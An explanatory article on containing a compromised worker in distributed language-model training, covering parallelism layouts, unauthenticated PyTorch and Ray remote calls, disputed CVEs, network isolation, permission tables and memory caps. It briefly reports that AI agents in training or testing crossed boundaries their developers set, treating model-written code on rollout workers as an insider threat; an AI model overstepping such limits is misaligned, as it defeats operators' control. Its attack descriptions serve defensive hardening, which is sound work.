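# Containing a compromised worker in distributed AI training

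## How training workers depend on one another

Distributed training spreads the training of a single AI model over many machines. Developers of large language models have little choice but to train this way, because the model and its working data exceed the memory of any one processor and the computation would take far too long. For example, the largest version of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that training this version took roughly three months on up to 4,096 graphics processing units (GPUs), and used more than 6 million GPU-hours.

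Machines in a distributed training run use one another's results largely without checking them. A machine that computes incorrectly, or that an intruder controls, can therefore spoil work far beyond its own share. Containing a compromised worker means limiting that damage. A worker is a process that does part of the training computation, usually with one worker per GPU. A node is a server, including its GPUs, network cards and management controllers, that hosts several workers. The blast radius is everything that one compromised node can run, read, change or stop before operators remove it.

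### One training step

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. In the forward pass, the model turns a batch of text into predictions, layer by layer. A formula then measures the gap between the predictions and the real text as a single number, the loss. The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter grew slightly. The optimizer then moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

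Adam, one of the most popular optimizers, updates each parameter using two running quantities: a time-averaged gradient (the momentum) and a measure of the gradient's variance. Each gradient therefore affects later steps as well, and anyone undoing a bad gradient has to account for those effects.

To process more text per step, engineers run several full copies of the model, called replicas. Each replica starts the step with the same parameters and works through its own share of the batch. The replicas then combine their gradients in an all-reduce, an operation that leaves every participant holding the sum of all the inputs. With R replicas, dividing by R gives the average

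g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_R) / R

and every replica passes this same g to its optimizer, so the copies stay identical. This arrangement is data parallelism. Nothing in the formula tests whether g₃, say, is correct. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, point out that a single corrupted gradient from one node can contaminate the update for all workers, and that the summing also hides where the corruption came from.

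The workers also depend on one another's timing. *Distributed communication package* (2017, last updated in June 2026), the documentation for the distributed features of the widely used open-source training library PyTorch, explains that start-up blocks until every process has joined. During the run, an all-reduce cannot finish until every participant has taken part, so one worker can halt a thousand others by not responding. When PyTorch uses NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, it waits ten minutes by default, then aborts the operation and crashes the process. Hangs are common even without an attacker. Wan and colleagues counted 5,506 of them in three months of ByteDance's training jobs, about a tenth of all recorded incidents.

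### Splitting one model over many GPUs

Data parallelism alone stops working once a replica no longer fits on one GPU. *ZeRO* (2019), the paper that introduced the now common way of dividing training memory among GPUs, gives the memory needed to train with Adam in mixed precision, where the model computes with 16-bit numbers and the optimizer keeps 32-bit ones. Each parameter needs 2 bytes for its value, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimizer state (a 32-bit copy of the parameter, the momentum and the variance). At 16 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 gigabytes, plus room for the intermediate results of the forward pass. Each GPU in a current eight-GPU NVIDIA server has 180 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1,440.

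Engineers therefore split the model in two directions. Pipeline parallelism places consecutive blocks of layers, called pipeline stages, on different groups of GPUs. In the forward pass, each stage sends its outputs, called activations, to the next stage. In the backward pass, each stage returns activation gradients to the stage before it. To keep all stages busy, the software splits each replica's share of the batch into micro-batches and feeds them in one after another.

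Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across several GPUs, which each compute part of a layer and then combine their results. This requires a lot of communication. *H2* (2025), which describes training on a cluster of mixed chip types, counts two all-reduces in the forward pass of every Transformer block, the repeated unit of a language model. A model with 80 such blocks therefore needs 160 all-reduces per micro-batch in the forward pass alone. Engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within a node because the links between GPUs are fastest there. The Apertus team fixed tensor parallelism at four GPUs per group because each Alps node has four GPUs, and tuned the other two forms of parallelism around that.

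Training can combine several forms of parallelism, and the number of GPUs is the product of their sizes. *Parallelism Strategy Chaining for Fast Training Convergence* (Kang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 GPUs arranged as two replicas, each with four pipeline stages of four GPUs. A batch of 16 samples is split evenly between the replicas, and each replica passes its eight samples through its pipeline as four micro-batches of two.

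One more division matters a great deal for security. In plain data parallelism every replica stores the full optimizer state and performs the same update, which wastes memory. ZeRO removes the duplication by giving each replica sole charge of one slice:

1. A reduce-scatter adds up the gradients, but each worker receives only the part of the sum that belongs to its own slice.
2. Each worker updates the parameters in its slice, using optimizer state that no other worker holds.
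3. An all-gather sends the updated parameters to every replica.

Efficient all-reduces already consist of a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, so the change adds no traffic. According to *Canzona* (2026), NVIDIA's training library Megatron implements it by packing parameters and gradients into long continuous buffers and having each worker update only its assigned range. The worker that updates a slice is called its shard owner, and the other workers copy whatever parameters it sends.

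### An example cluster

A cluster of 128 nodes with eight GPUs each might train a 70-billion-parameter model as 32 replicas. Each replica has four pipeline stages, and tensor parallelism splits each stage across the eight GPUs of one node. A replica therefore occupies four nodes, and the 32 replicas use all 1,024 GPUs (8 × 4 × 32).

The hardware follows NVIDIA's (2025) reference architecture for the DGX SuperPOD, which builds clusters from units of 32 such nodes and focuses on the four-unit version with 128. (Its wiring table lists 127 because one node is replaced by network management equipment.) The size is ordinary too. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the successor model, reports that the 70-billion-parameter run used 512 of the four-GPU Alps nodes, which have twice as many GPUs in total as the 128-node cluster.

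| Quantity | Value in the example cluster |
|---|---|
| Parameters in one pipeline stage | 70 billion / 4 = 17.5 billion |
| Parameters each GPU computes with | 17.5 billion / 8 ≈ 2.19 billion |
| Weight of one node's gradient in the average for its stage | 1/32 |
| Parameters one node alone updates, if the replicas shard the optimizer state | 17.5 billion / 32 ≈ 547 million, or 1/128 of the model |
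| The same, for one GPU | about 68 million |

Each node therefore holds one stage of one replica and contributes 1/32 of that stage's averaged gradient. If the replicas shard the optimizer state, the node also holds the cluster's only copy of the momentum, variance and precise values of about 547 million parameters.

Sharding is optional here because the parameters, gradients and optimizer state fit in each GPU's 180 gigabytes either way. They take 35 gigabytes per GPU without sharding and about 9.6 with it. Sharding leaves more memory for longer texts or larger micro-batches. If every replica keeps the full state, the same update is computed 32 times, but the designer can compare the 32 copies.

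In reinforcement learning, a later phase of training, the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. Some nodes become rollout workers, which generate the attempts and often run code that the model wrote. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on a software system for this phase, describes using 16 nodes to train a 744-billion-parameter model on coding tasks in a terminal. Eight nodes generated attempts while the other eight trained the model. If the example cluster divided its nodes in the same proportion, 64 of them would produce training data from the model's own actions.

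### Paths from one node to the others

Workers need control messages before they can exchange gradients, because they first have to find one another, a process PyTorch calls rendezvous. Each worker learns its rank (its number in the run), the total number of workers and the location of a key/value store that all of them can access. A coordinator process starts the run, assigns the ranks and tracks which workers are alive. Some frameworks add remote procedure calls (RPCs), messages that make another process run a function and return the result. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* states that the library's distributed features include no authorization protocol and accept connections from anywhere.

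Most of the traffic consists of gradients, activations and updated parameters, which travel over the compute fabric, a fast network between the nodes. The layout determines which nodes need to communicate. A node in the second stage exchanges activations with two nodes in its own replica and gradients with the 31 nodes that hold the same stage in other replicas. Apart from a few small cluster-wide sums, it needs to communicate with only 33 of the other 127 nodes, but the network connects it to all of them.

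Much of this traffic uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. Unlike ordinary messages, these transfers bypass any check that runs on the receiving processor.

Workers also depend on one another indirectly, through shared storage. The Apertus runs read about 63 terabytes of prepared text from a common file system, and the nodes loaded their container images (the packaged software that each worker runs) from shared storage as well. Training also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the training state from which the whole cluster restarts after a failure. A node with permission to alter an image or a checkpoint can reach every node that later loads it, without sending any of them a packet. NVIDIA's design puts storage traffic on a separate fabric to keep it from slowing down the computation,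 according to NVIDIA's administration guide. This separation doesn't limit which files a node may write.

The management network that NVIDIA calls in-band carries provisioning, internet access and other services that users need. The out-of-band management network connects the baseboard management controllers, small processors on each server's motherboard that let administrators monitor and restart it remotely. These controllers work independently of the operating system. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a public draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that the controllers can change boot settings and install firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. The draft also lists published weaknesses that let an attacker move from a controller into the server it manages.

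### Faults and three levels of attacker

Wrong results are often accidental. For instance, a defective chip may get a multiplication wrong and report no error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Such faults are hard to trace. In one case at ByteDance, the error came and went unpredictably, and engineers needed more than eight hours of offline stress testing to identify the faulty machines.

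An attacker's reach depends on how deep the intrusion goes. An attacker who compromises one process controls one worker and has whatever permissions the training job gave it. The attacker can then read that worker's part of the model, send messages to its peers, and feed false partial results to the seven other workers on the node through tensor parallelism.

A compromised host is much worse than a compromised worker. Guo and Tomlinson describe breakout attacks, in which malicious code escapes from a container or virtual machine to the server underneath. An attacker who controls the host's operating system can normally read and change the memory of all eight workers, and use the node's network cards, credentials and mounted storage. Separating the workers on a node from one another no longer helps once the host is compromised, so the node is the natural unit for measuring the blast radius.

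In a platform compromise, the attacker controls the firmware or the physical hardware. Stopping the process or reinstalling the operating system does not remove the attacker, because malicious firmware can survive a reinstall and even a change of disks. The operator has to restore the firmware from a trusted source or take the machine out of service. One way to look for this kind of tampering is remote attestation, which provides signed evidence of the firmware and software a machine has loaded.

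In 2026, AI agents being trained or tested also crossed boundaries their developers had set, and Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents among a data center's potential insiders. Model-written code is therefore a possible source of attack. In the example cluster, this applies especially to the rollout workers, which may run such code routinely.

It may not matter whether a worker sends bad numbers because of a fault or an attack. The research literature often assumes a Byzantine worker, which can send anything for either reason. A defense that withstands a Byzantine worker also handles a broken chip. But a defense designed for broken chips does not necessarily stop an attacker, who, unlike a broken chip, can deliberately send values just below the detection thresholds.

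### Three meanings of "bounding memory"

Proposals to contain a worker often include bounding its memory, and the phrase covers three limits that have little to do with one another.

One limit is on how much memory a peer can make a worker allocate, which size limits and quotas can enforce. A message that announces an enormous payload, or a flood of small requests that the receiver has to store, can exhaust the receiving process's memory and kill it. Memory can also run out by accident. Wan and colleagues recorded 5,567 incidents in which a machine ran out of main memory, again about a tenth of the total.

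A memory quota does not limit a peer's reach, which is the set of addresses it can read or write. A peer with RDMA write access to the wrong region can alter existing parameters without using any new memory. In the example cluster, the 547 million parameters that a node alone updates are an obvious target, as are the buffers that hold incoming gradients.

The remaining limit is on what state survives a restart. Operators can remove a hijacked node within minutes and still restart from a checkpoint that contains its influence, both in the parameters and in Adam's running averages. Altered firmware and altered container images on shared storage also survive a restart. Even a cluster with strict quotas and tightly controlled RDMA can reload the damage every time it restarts.

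### Containing code and containing numbers

A compromised worker can corrupt training without running code on its peers. Suppose workers accept only a few fixed message types, no peer can make another run a function of its choosing, RDMA reaches only the intended buffers, and every connection is authenticated. A hijacked worker in this cluster still has to send gradients, and it can send an array with the right shape, number format and timing but with values that damage the model. These controls would all let that array through, so false gradients need a separate defense.

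How far a false number spreads depends on which of the node's jobs produced it. A false gradient enters the average with a weight of 1/32, but the sender also chooses the gradient's size and can offset that weight by making the error 32 times larger.

Activations pass from one stage to the next with no averaging, which makes the source of corruption harder to locate. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a study of pipeline training on untrusted machines, shows that a corrupted activation can grow as it passes through later layers and become noticeable only several stages on. Suspicion may then fall on a worker that computed correctly from bad inputs. In the example cluster, one hijacked node can distort the gradients of all four stages by sending false activations to the stages after it and false activation gradients to the ones before it. The three properly working nodes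 then submit the distorted gradients as their own.

The shard owner has the most direct influence. It sends finished parameters to the 31 other nodes that hold the same stage, which copy them as they arrive. If the owner sends false values, all 32 replicas then contain them at full strength, across up to 1/128 of the model.

Robust aggregation combines gradients so that a minority of arbitrary inputs has limited effect. This protects against false gradients from individual replicas, but not against a shard owner that falsifies the parameters after the gradients have been combined. It also needs several replicas, and some runs have only one. *Miles v0.1* describes a 744-billion-parameter run in which the other forms of parallelism used all 32 training GPUs, leaving a single replica.

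## Restricting what one worker can ask of another

Several widely used frameworks let one training worker make its peers run functions, so an attacker who controls one worker can take over the rest. Workers have to send each other numbers, but most of these function calls serve no purpose in an ordinary training run, so an operator can often remove them with little disruption.

### How a remote call becomes running code

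An RPC goes through five stages:

1. **Connect.** The caller opens a connection to an address and port where the receiving process listens.
2. **Authenticate.** The receiver checks who is calling.
3. **Deserialize.** The receiver turns the incoming bytes back into objects in its memory.
4. **Dispatch.** The receiver selects the function that the message asks for.
5. **Execute.** The receiver runs that function with its own permissions and returns the result.

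A conventional service lets callers choose by name from a short list of functions that its developers wrote for remote use. PyTorch's RPC package, `torch.distributed.rpc`, has no such list. According to PyTorch's *Distributed RPC Framework* (2019), documentation last updated in May 2026, the caller names a destination worker and supplies any Python function along with its arguments. Researchers can therefore try a new distributed algorithm without changing the receiving side, but the same design lets every connected peer run code of its choice on that worker.

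A message can run code on the receiving worker even before that worker dispatches the requested function. Python programs often serialize objects with pickle, a format that can instruct the receiver to import and call a function while rebuilding the objects. Standard pickle refers to functions by name, so the receiver must already have them, but every Python installation includes functions that execute text as code. An extension called cloudpickle can include a function's code in the message. If the receiver loads a pickled message before checking whether it allows the requested function, malicious code may already have run by the time it checks.

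### PyTorch's disputed vulnerabilities

Researchers have reported this behavior as a vulnerability several times. The best-known report is CVE-2024-5480, an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. *CVE-2024-5480 Detail* (2024), in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a worker that serializes a function and sends it to the master node, which executes it without validation. Arghire, in *Critical PyTorch Vulnerability Can Lead to Sensitive AI Data Theft*, reported a severity score of 10, the maximum, and a $1,500 reward for the finder. The entry appeared in June 2024 and was withdrawn on 1 October 2024, according to *CVE-2024-5480* (2024), a record in the open vulnerability database OSV.

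CVE-2024-48063 followed the same month. It concerns RemoteModule, a feature for placing part of a model on another worker. According to its description, multiple parties dispute it because the behavior is intended in PyTorch. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* calls it a non-issue but lists version 2.6.0 as vulnerable and unfixed, whereas OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024) lists version 2.5.0 as fixed. A scanner that uses only OSV's database would not flag a cluster running 2.6.0.

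A third report, CVE-2024-7804, also described code execution through a serialized function. GitLab's *CVE-2024-7804* (2025) marks the advisory as withdrawn because it describes "known functionality of PyTorch", and Red Hat's *CVE-2024-7804* gives the same reason for the CVE's rejection.

The *Security Policy* shipped with PyTorch 2.6 says that the distributed features are for internal communication only and that they lack authorization and encryption for performance reasons. It also warns that anyone who can reach the network they use can run any code with the permissions of the account that started PyTorch.

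This position is partly reasonable. The feature is meant to run the caller's function, so there is no bug to patch, and a well-isolated network does keep outsiders away. But a compromised worker is already on the trusted network. If the example cluster ran this package on all its workers, an attacker with one process could run functions on the 1,016 workers of the other 127 nodes without needing a second vulnerability. Each function would have the training job's permissions on its node, including access to parameters, credentials and checkpoints. Rejecting the CVEs left the operator responsible for preventing this attack.

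Upgrading does not help either. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user describes upgrading from version 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 to clear a scanner's warning and still getting the same warning.

Many training jobs never use the RPC package, which accepts calls only after the program initializes it. But the security policy also covers two components that are harder to avoid: c10d, the layer beneath operations such as all-reduce, and TCPStore, the key/value store for rendezvous.

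### Ray and Monarch

Ray is a framework for running Python code across a cluster, and many reinforcement-learning systems use it to coordinate rollout workers and trainers. According to Ray's *Security*, anyone who can reach the ports of its dashboard, job interface or remote client can execute arbitrary code on the cluster. The job interface is easier to abuse than PyTorch's RPC package because it accepts whole programs, so an intruder doesn't need to know anything about the training run.

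In March 2024 the security company Oligo described a campaign it named ShadowRay, in which attackers used Ray job interfaces exposed to the internet to mine cryptocurrency and collect credentials.

Until late 2025, open-source Ray did not authenticate these requests, as Saglam (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*. Version 2.52.0 added token authentication, which requires callers to present a shared secret, but left it off by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* rated the severity of that default 9.3 out of 10. The CVE program rejected this report too. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), it did so because the vendor's security model did not treat the default as a vulnerability and because the entry conflicted with an earlier one, CVE-2023-48022.

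Ray has since begun turning on token authentication by default, for local clusters in version 2.59 and for all clusters in version 2.61, according to its guide to the feature. An operator who starts a multi-node cluster on a version before 2.61 still has to enable it.

Even with the token on, an attacker who controls one node can read the token and submit jobs to the whole cluster. Every node holds the same token, by default in an unencrypted file, and it does not expire. Ray also does not try to isolate jobs from one another within a cluster, and its documentation recommends separate clusters for workloads that need isolation. In the reinforcement-learning phase of the example, that would mean one Ray cluster for the 64 rollout nodes and another for the 64 training nodes. This setup would need extra software to carry the model's attempts to the training nodes and updated parameters back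 to the rollout nodes.

Monarch is a newer PyTorch framework in which a single Python program, the controller, runs the whole job. In PyTorch's published examples, the controller starts a Python class on a group of processes and then calls the class's methods by name. Whoever can start a class chooses its methods, so they work as a list of permitted requests only if nobody but the controller can start one. Oracle's description of a Monarch training system covers scheduling, recovery and speed, but not how workers authenticate the controller. A designer should therefore try to start a class on the intended release, first from a machine without credentials and then from an ordinary worker.

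### Removing services and closing addresses

The easiest restriction is to switch off whatever the run does not use. If the training program does not need PyTorch's RPC package, the operator can block its initialization and reject programs that call it. The operator can also disable interactive clients, notebooks, job dashboards and debugging ports. Engineers lose some convenience, especially when a run fails at night and they want to inspect a live process. As a compromise, they can open a debugging service for a limited time on a node they have already removed from the run.

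The services that remain should each listen on one network address. A service that listens on all of a node's addresses is available on every network the node joins, even if it was meant for only one. The guidance for vLLM, a system for running trained models that often serves as the engine of rollout workers, is to set a specific address rather than rely on the default. AMD recently confirmed that its tool for reporting GPU metrics listened without restriction, which could let a remote attacker change GPU settings without logging in. Only the Debian package had the problem, not the container versions.

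Binding a service to one address requires little beyond keeping the configuration correct on each node. It doesn't block callers on the chosen network, and an attacker who controls the host can start another service elsewhere.

### Separating the networks

The example cluster already has separate fabrics for computation and storage, along with in-band and out-of-band management networks. Control messages such as heartbeats would normally share the in-band network with provisioning and internet access. These messages should have their own virtual network, so that a process downloading packages has no route to the coordinator.

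Separate networks provide little containment by themselves, because each node is attached to all of them. An attacker with control of the host can send traffic on each one. The useful restriction is a rule for every network about which machines a node may contact:

- On the out-of-band network, only administrators' machines should reach the baseboard management controllers. A training node has no reason to contact another node's controller.
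- On the control network, a training node needs the coordinator and basic services such as name lookup.
- On the storage network, a node needs the storage servers but not other training nodes.
- On the compute fabric, a node needs 33 of the other 127 nodes, plus a few more for the cluster-wide sums.

The last rule would cut the number of ordered node pairs on the compute fabric from 128 × 127 = 16,256 to about 128 × 33 = 4,224. It is also the hardest to maintain, because each node's 33 peers depend on the pipeline stage it holds, so the rules must change whenever a spare replaces a failed machine. If the rules are out of date, a blocked connection looks like a hang, and the job may wait for NCCL's ten-minute timeout before it crashes.

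Some platforms automate part of this work. Red Hat's OpenShift AI 3.0, for example, enforces network isolation for Ray clusters by default. But network rules cannot distinguish a harmless heartbeat from a malicious request sent to the same port.

### Authenticating both ends

With mutual TLS, the caller and the receiver each prove their identity with a certificate and then encrypt the connection. The receiver must identify the caller's role before it can decide what to allow. The caller must also verify the receiver, or an attacker could impersonate the coordinator and collect whatever workers send it.

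Mutual TLS is practical for some kinds of distributed training. NVIDIA FLARE, a system for training one model across several organizations, uses it by default, according to NVIDIA's *Communication Security*. The added work includes issuing and renewing certificates, and an expired certificate can stop a run.

But a compromised worker has a valid certificate. *Remote Security*, in the documentation for Apache Pekko, a toolkit for distributed applications, warns that an attacker can obtain a valid certificate by compromising any node that holds one from the same issuing system. If the certificate only proves membership in the cluster, the attacker can do everything a member can do. Certificates should therefore name a job and a role, such as "training worker", so that the receiver can check them against a list of permissions. A shared token like Ray's cannot support this because workers in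 every role present the same secret.

Authentication also has to cover every entry point, and it is easy to miss one. Ray's *Token Authentication* explains that all of Ray's C++ servers for gRPC, a common RPC system, inherit the token check automatically, but developers must add it by hand to each new HTTP service. Saglam notes that Ray exempts some connections within a node because it treats the node as a trusted context. A hijacked process can use those connections to reach Ray services on its own node without a token.

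### Named methods and typed messages

Once the receiver knows the caller's role, it can check whether that role may call the requested method. This check should come before deserialization. gRPC sends the method name separately from its arguments, so a server can refuse a call without decoding the arguments.

The arguments should use a typed format such as Protocol Buffers, where developers define each field in advance as a number, text or a choice from a list. The decoder fills in values and never calls a function that the sender names. This is safer than filtering pickle. Researchers have recently broken PyTorch's restricted pickle loader for checkpoint files twice (OSV, *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, 2025; GitLab, *CVE-2026-24747*, 2026).

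A typed message can still cause harm if the receiver treats its contents as code. If the receiver runs a shell command from a text field, the caller gets code execution just as with pickle. A file path is almost as bad if the receiver loads a program from it. The method that starts a run should accept only the number of a configuration that someone has already approved. Decoders can also have bugs, although a small fixed format leaves less room for them.

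The main drawback is reduced flexibility. Developers have to define each method, assign it to roles and update both the caller and the receiver when it changes. Researchers who rewrite their training algorithm every week will find this irritating, and they may reasonably keep an unrestricted framework on a small separate cluster.

### A permission table for the example cluster

The cluster's 1,024 workers need very few control methods for ordinary training. The table assumes one coordinator and a metrics collector that reads from an exporter, a monitoring service, on each node.

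| Method and arguments | Worker | Coordinator | Metrics collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register (node identity, software version) | May call coordinator | No | No |
| Heartbeat (step number, status code) | May call coordinator | No | No |
| Report error (code from a fixed list) | May call coordinator | No | No |
| Start (rank, number of an approved configuration) | No | May call workers | No |
| Save checkpoint (step number) | No | May call workers | No |
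| Stop (reason code) | No | May call workers | No |
| Read metrics (no arguments) | No | No | May call exporters |
| Run a supplied function (anything) | No | No | No |

Suppose a job has 1,024 workers and one coordinator, and any of these processes can initially call any other. That gives 1,025 × 1,024 = 1,049,600 caller-to-target pairs, of which 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 are from one worker to another. Removing the worker-to-worker pairs leaves 2,048, since each worker can call the coordinator and the coordinator can call each worker. The metrics collector adds another 128, one for each node's exporter.

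The eight workers on a hijacked node can no longer directly call any of the 1,016 workers on other nodes. But an attacker who takes over the coordinator through one of its three remaining methods can then command every worker, so the drop from 1,016 to zero overstates how safe the cluster is.

The coordinator therefore deserves most of the protection. It should run on a machine that executes no model code, and the operator can split its work between two processes. One receives and records heartbeats, while the other reads the records and sends start and stop commands. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the first process can then falsify the records but can't directly control the workers.

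A compromised worker can also send false reports that the rules permit. It can report errors that never happened and trigger needless restarts, so the coordinator should remove a worker that keeps doing this instead of restarting the whole job each time.

Reinforcement learning needs one more method, which lets rollout workers submit the model's attempts to a data buffer. The 512 rollout workers in the example would have no permission to call training workers. This restriction matters more for rollout workers than for other workers because they may run code written by the model.

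### Deadlines and rate limits

Even a permitted method can keep the receiver busy for a long time. PyTorch's RPC calls time out after 60 seconds by default, and a setting of 0 disables the timeout. The timeout frees only the caller, so the receiver needs its own limit on how long it works on a request. Otherwise an attacker can start many slow requests and abandon them.

Rate limits should apply to each caller separately. If every worker in the example sends a heartbeat every ten seconds, the coordinator receives about 102 per second. A single cluster-wide limit of, say, 200 per second would let one hijacked worker use up the allowance. The coordinator would then miss heartbeats from healthy workers, treat them as failed and perhaps stop the run. With separate limits, the attacker can exhaust only its own allowance.

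The limits also have to allow for legitimate bursts. All 1,024 workers register within moments of a restart, and a checkpoint can delay many replies at once. Limits based on quiet periods will cause failures during these bursts. Message sizes need limits too, since a few very large requests can do as much damage as many small ones.

### Gradient traffic outside these controls

Method permissions do not apply to all-reduces and other collective operations, which use their own connections. PyTorch leaves these connections as open as its RPCs, and other libraries have the same weakness. The *Security disclosure* for XGBoost, which trains decision-tree models, acknowledges that the library's collective operations lack authentication. Some XGBoost workers also exchange pickled data, so the library relies on a secured network.

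Gradients are arrays of numbers and cannot carry code by themselves, but PyTorch also offers collective operations that use pickle to send arbitrary Python objects. The *Distributed communication package* documentation warns that unpickling such data can execute code. Removing every RPC between workers does not close this path if the training program uses an object collective, even just to share a configuration. Engineers should search the program for these calls and replace them with plain arrays or typed messages.

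The key/value store, TCPStore, does not authorize its callers, so a hijacked worker may be able to overwrite an entry that other workers use to find their peers. Operators can at least restrict its port to the nodes in the current run. Letting each worker write only its own entries would be safer, but it requires changes to the software.

Gradients are harder to encrypt than control messages because of their volume, and ordinary network software can be too slow to carry them. Oracle trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps on two nodes with 16 GPUs. The run took 6,389 seconds when gradients between replicas traveled over a software-based TCP network and 2,566 seconds when they traveled over RDMA. Oracle did not test encryption, and the ratio could differ on a larger cluster, but the result suggests that sending gradients through an ordinary encrypted tunnel could more than double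 the training time.

Turning on encryption may also leave some traffic uncovered. In Dynamo, NVIDIA's system for running trained models across many machines, the settings that encrypt requests to workers do not cover a separate channel for cache events. NVIDIA's *TLS Configuration* notes that this channel stays unencrypted when it uses the ZMQ messaging library. Encryption also does not restrain a hijacked worker that takes part in the exchange, since the worker has the keys.

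### Monitoring services as a way in

Designers easily overlook monitoring when they list the services on a node. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter reads each GPU's temperature, memory use, power consumption and errors, and publishes them over HTTP for a collector. *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (Markovic, 2026) reported in October that researchers at the security company Lava had found more than 2,000 servers exposing the exporter to the internet, none of which required authentication. In four scans between March and May, these servers reported over 12,000 GPUs.

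About a quarter of the servers also exposed debugging pages for measuring the exporter's own performance. Some of these pages keep a request open for as long as the caller chooses, and each open request uses memory, so enough simultaneous requests can crash the exporter. The Lava team first blamed the operators for exposing the pages, but then reproduced the behavior with NVIDIA's unmodified official container.

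NVIDIA published the flaw as CVE-2026-47483 on 28 July, with a severity score of 8.2. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) lists no known exploitation as of that date, and Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that NVIDIA has released a fix.

The flaw does not let an attacker run code, but a hijacked worker that can reach the exporters on other nodes could crash them, which could help hide an attack by leaving operators without GPU readings. Training jobs may also suffer. CERT.UG's *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter*, an advisory from Uganda's computer emergency response team, warns that prolonged abuse can destabilize the underlying host.

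In the example cluster, the operator should install the fix, turn off the debugging pages and let only the metrics collector connect to the 128 exporters. Each exporter also needs a memory limit so that it crashes before the training job runs short of memory. These steps protect the exporters on healthy nodes. An attacker who controls a host can still falsify that host's readings, so the operator should compare them with measurements taken elsewhere, such as power use at the rack.

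### Filtering outside the host

An ordinary firewall runs in the node's operating system. It can stop a hijacked process that lacks administrator rights, but an attacker who controls the operating system can switch it off. Filtering therefore has to happen in the network switches or on a separate processor in the node's network card.

NVIDIA's BlueField cards are an example of the second option. Each card has its own processor and operating system, and traffic to and from the host passes through it. NVIDIA claims that the card keeps enforcing its rules after the host is compromised, and that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass them. The claim is plausible because the rules are stored on the card rather than in the host's memory, but it depends on several conditions.

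The host must have no administrative access to the card. If the host's operating system can update the card or change its rules, an attacker who takes over that system can too. The traffic must also pass through the card. In the example's eight-GPU NVIDIA servers, BlueField cards serve the storage and in-band networks, while gradients use separate network cards. Rules on the BlueField cards can block a hijacked host from reaching other nodes' control services, but the operator has to restrict gradient traffic at the switches.

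A platform compromise may defeat the filter entirely, because an attacker who can alter the card's firmware can alter its rules. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* therefore recommends checking the software that the host, these cards and the baseboard management controllers load at startup.

The systems that administer this hardware need the same scrutiny, because an attacker who took one over could bypass many of the restrictions on individual workers. Training nodes should therefore have no route to these systems' administrative interfaces. In September 2026 NVIDIA disclosed 14 vulnerabilities in its Infrastructure Controller, which automates the management of physical servers. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that one was a hard-coded credential with a severity score of 9.8, and that version 2.0 fixes all 14.

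## Bounding the memory a peer can fill or reach

A peer that may call only a few approved methods can still crash the receiver if one of those calls makes the receiver allocate too much memory. Size caps and quotas limit these allocations, while RDMA permissions determine which existing memory a peer can reach.

### How a small message can use a lot of memory

Most protocols put a length field at the start of each message. If the receiver allocates a buffer of that length before the data arrives, a sender can announce 8 GiB and never send it. Linux usually assigns physical memory to a buffer only when a program writes to it, so the announcement alone may do little harm. But if the receiver fills the buffer with zeros, or locks it in place for the network card, the buffer takes up physical memory at once. The receiver should check the length against a cap before allocating the buffer.

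A compressed message can pass a size check on arrival and still fill memory when it is decompressed. DEFLATE, the format behind gzip, can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so 1 MiB may expand to roughly 1 GiB. The size cap therefore has to apply to the decompressed data as well, and the decompressor should stop as soon as its output reaches the limit. Typed messages can also grow when they are decoded. An empty list entry may take two bytes on the network and dozens in memory, so lists need a maximum number of entries.

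Many open requests can exhaust memory even when each one is small, as with the flaw that Markovic reported in NVIDIA's GPU exporter.

### Setting the caps

Suppose a service accepts messages of up to 64 MiB, and each of the other 127 nodes may have four messages outstanding. Together they can claim

127 × 4 × 64 MiB = 32,512 MiB = 31.75 GiB

With a cap of 1 MiB per message, the total falls to 508 MiB.

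If the receiver counts messages per node, a hijacked node can claim only its own share of memory, which is 256 MiB under the larger cap and 4 MiB under the smaller. If the receiver counts them per connection, one node can open 127 connections and claim the full 31.75 GiB. The receiver should therefore tie each allowance to the identity in the caller's certificate.

The example cluster's coordinator has more callers, since each of the 1,024 workers reports to it separately. If each worker sends four 64 MiB messages, together they could claim 256 GiB of memory. Heartbeats and error codes fit easily into 4 KiB, and capping messages at that size limits the total to 16 MiB.

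The receiver can also allocate all its message buffers when it starts. Once they are full, it stops reading from the network until it has processed a message, and the senders have to wait. Memory use then stays constant under any load. The memory set aside for buffers can't be used for anything else, and the designer has to divide the buffers among peers so that one peer can't occupy them all.

These caps cover only the allocations the developers thought of. As a backstop, Linux control groups can limit the total main memory that a group of processes uses. If the group exceeds `memory.high`, the kernel slows the processes down and reclaims memory from them. If it exceeds the hard limit, `memory.max`, and the kernel cannot free enough memory, the kernel kills a process in the group. Neither setting limits the memory on an NVIDIA GPU.

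### Why tensors need their own limits

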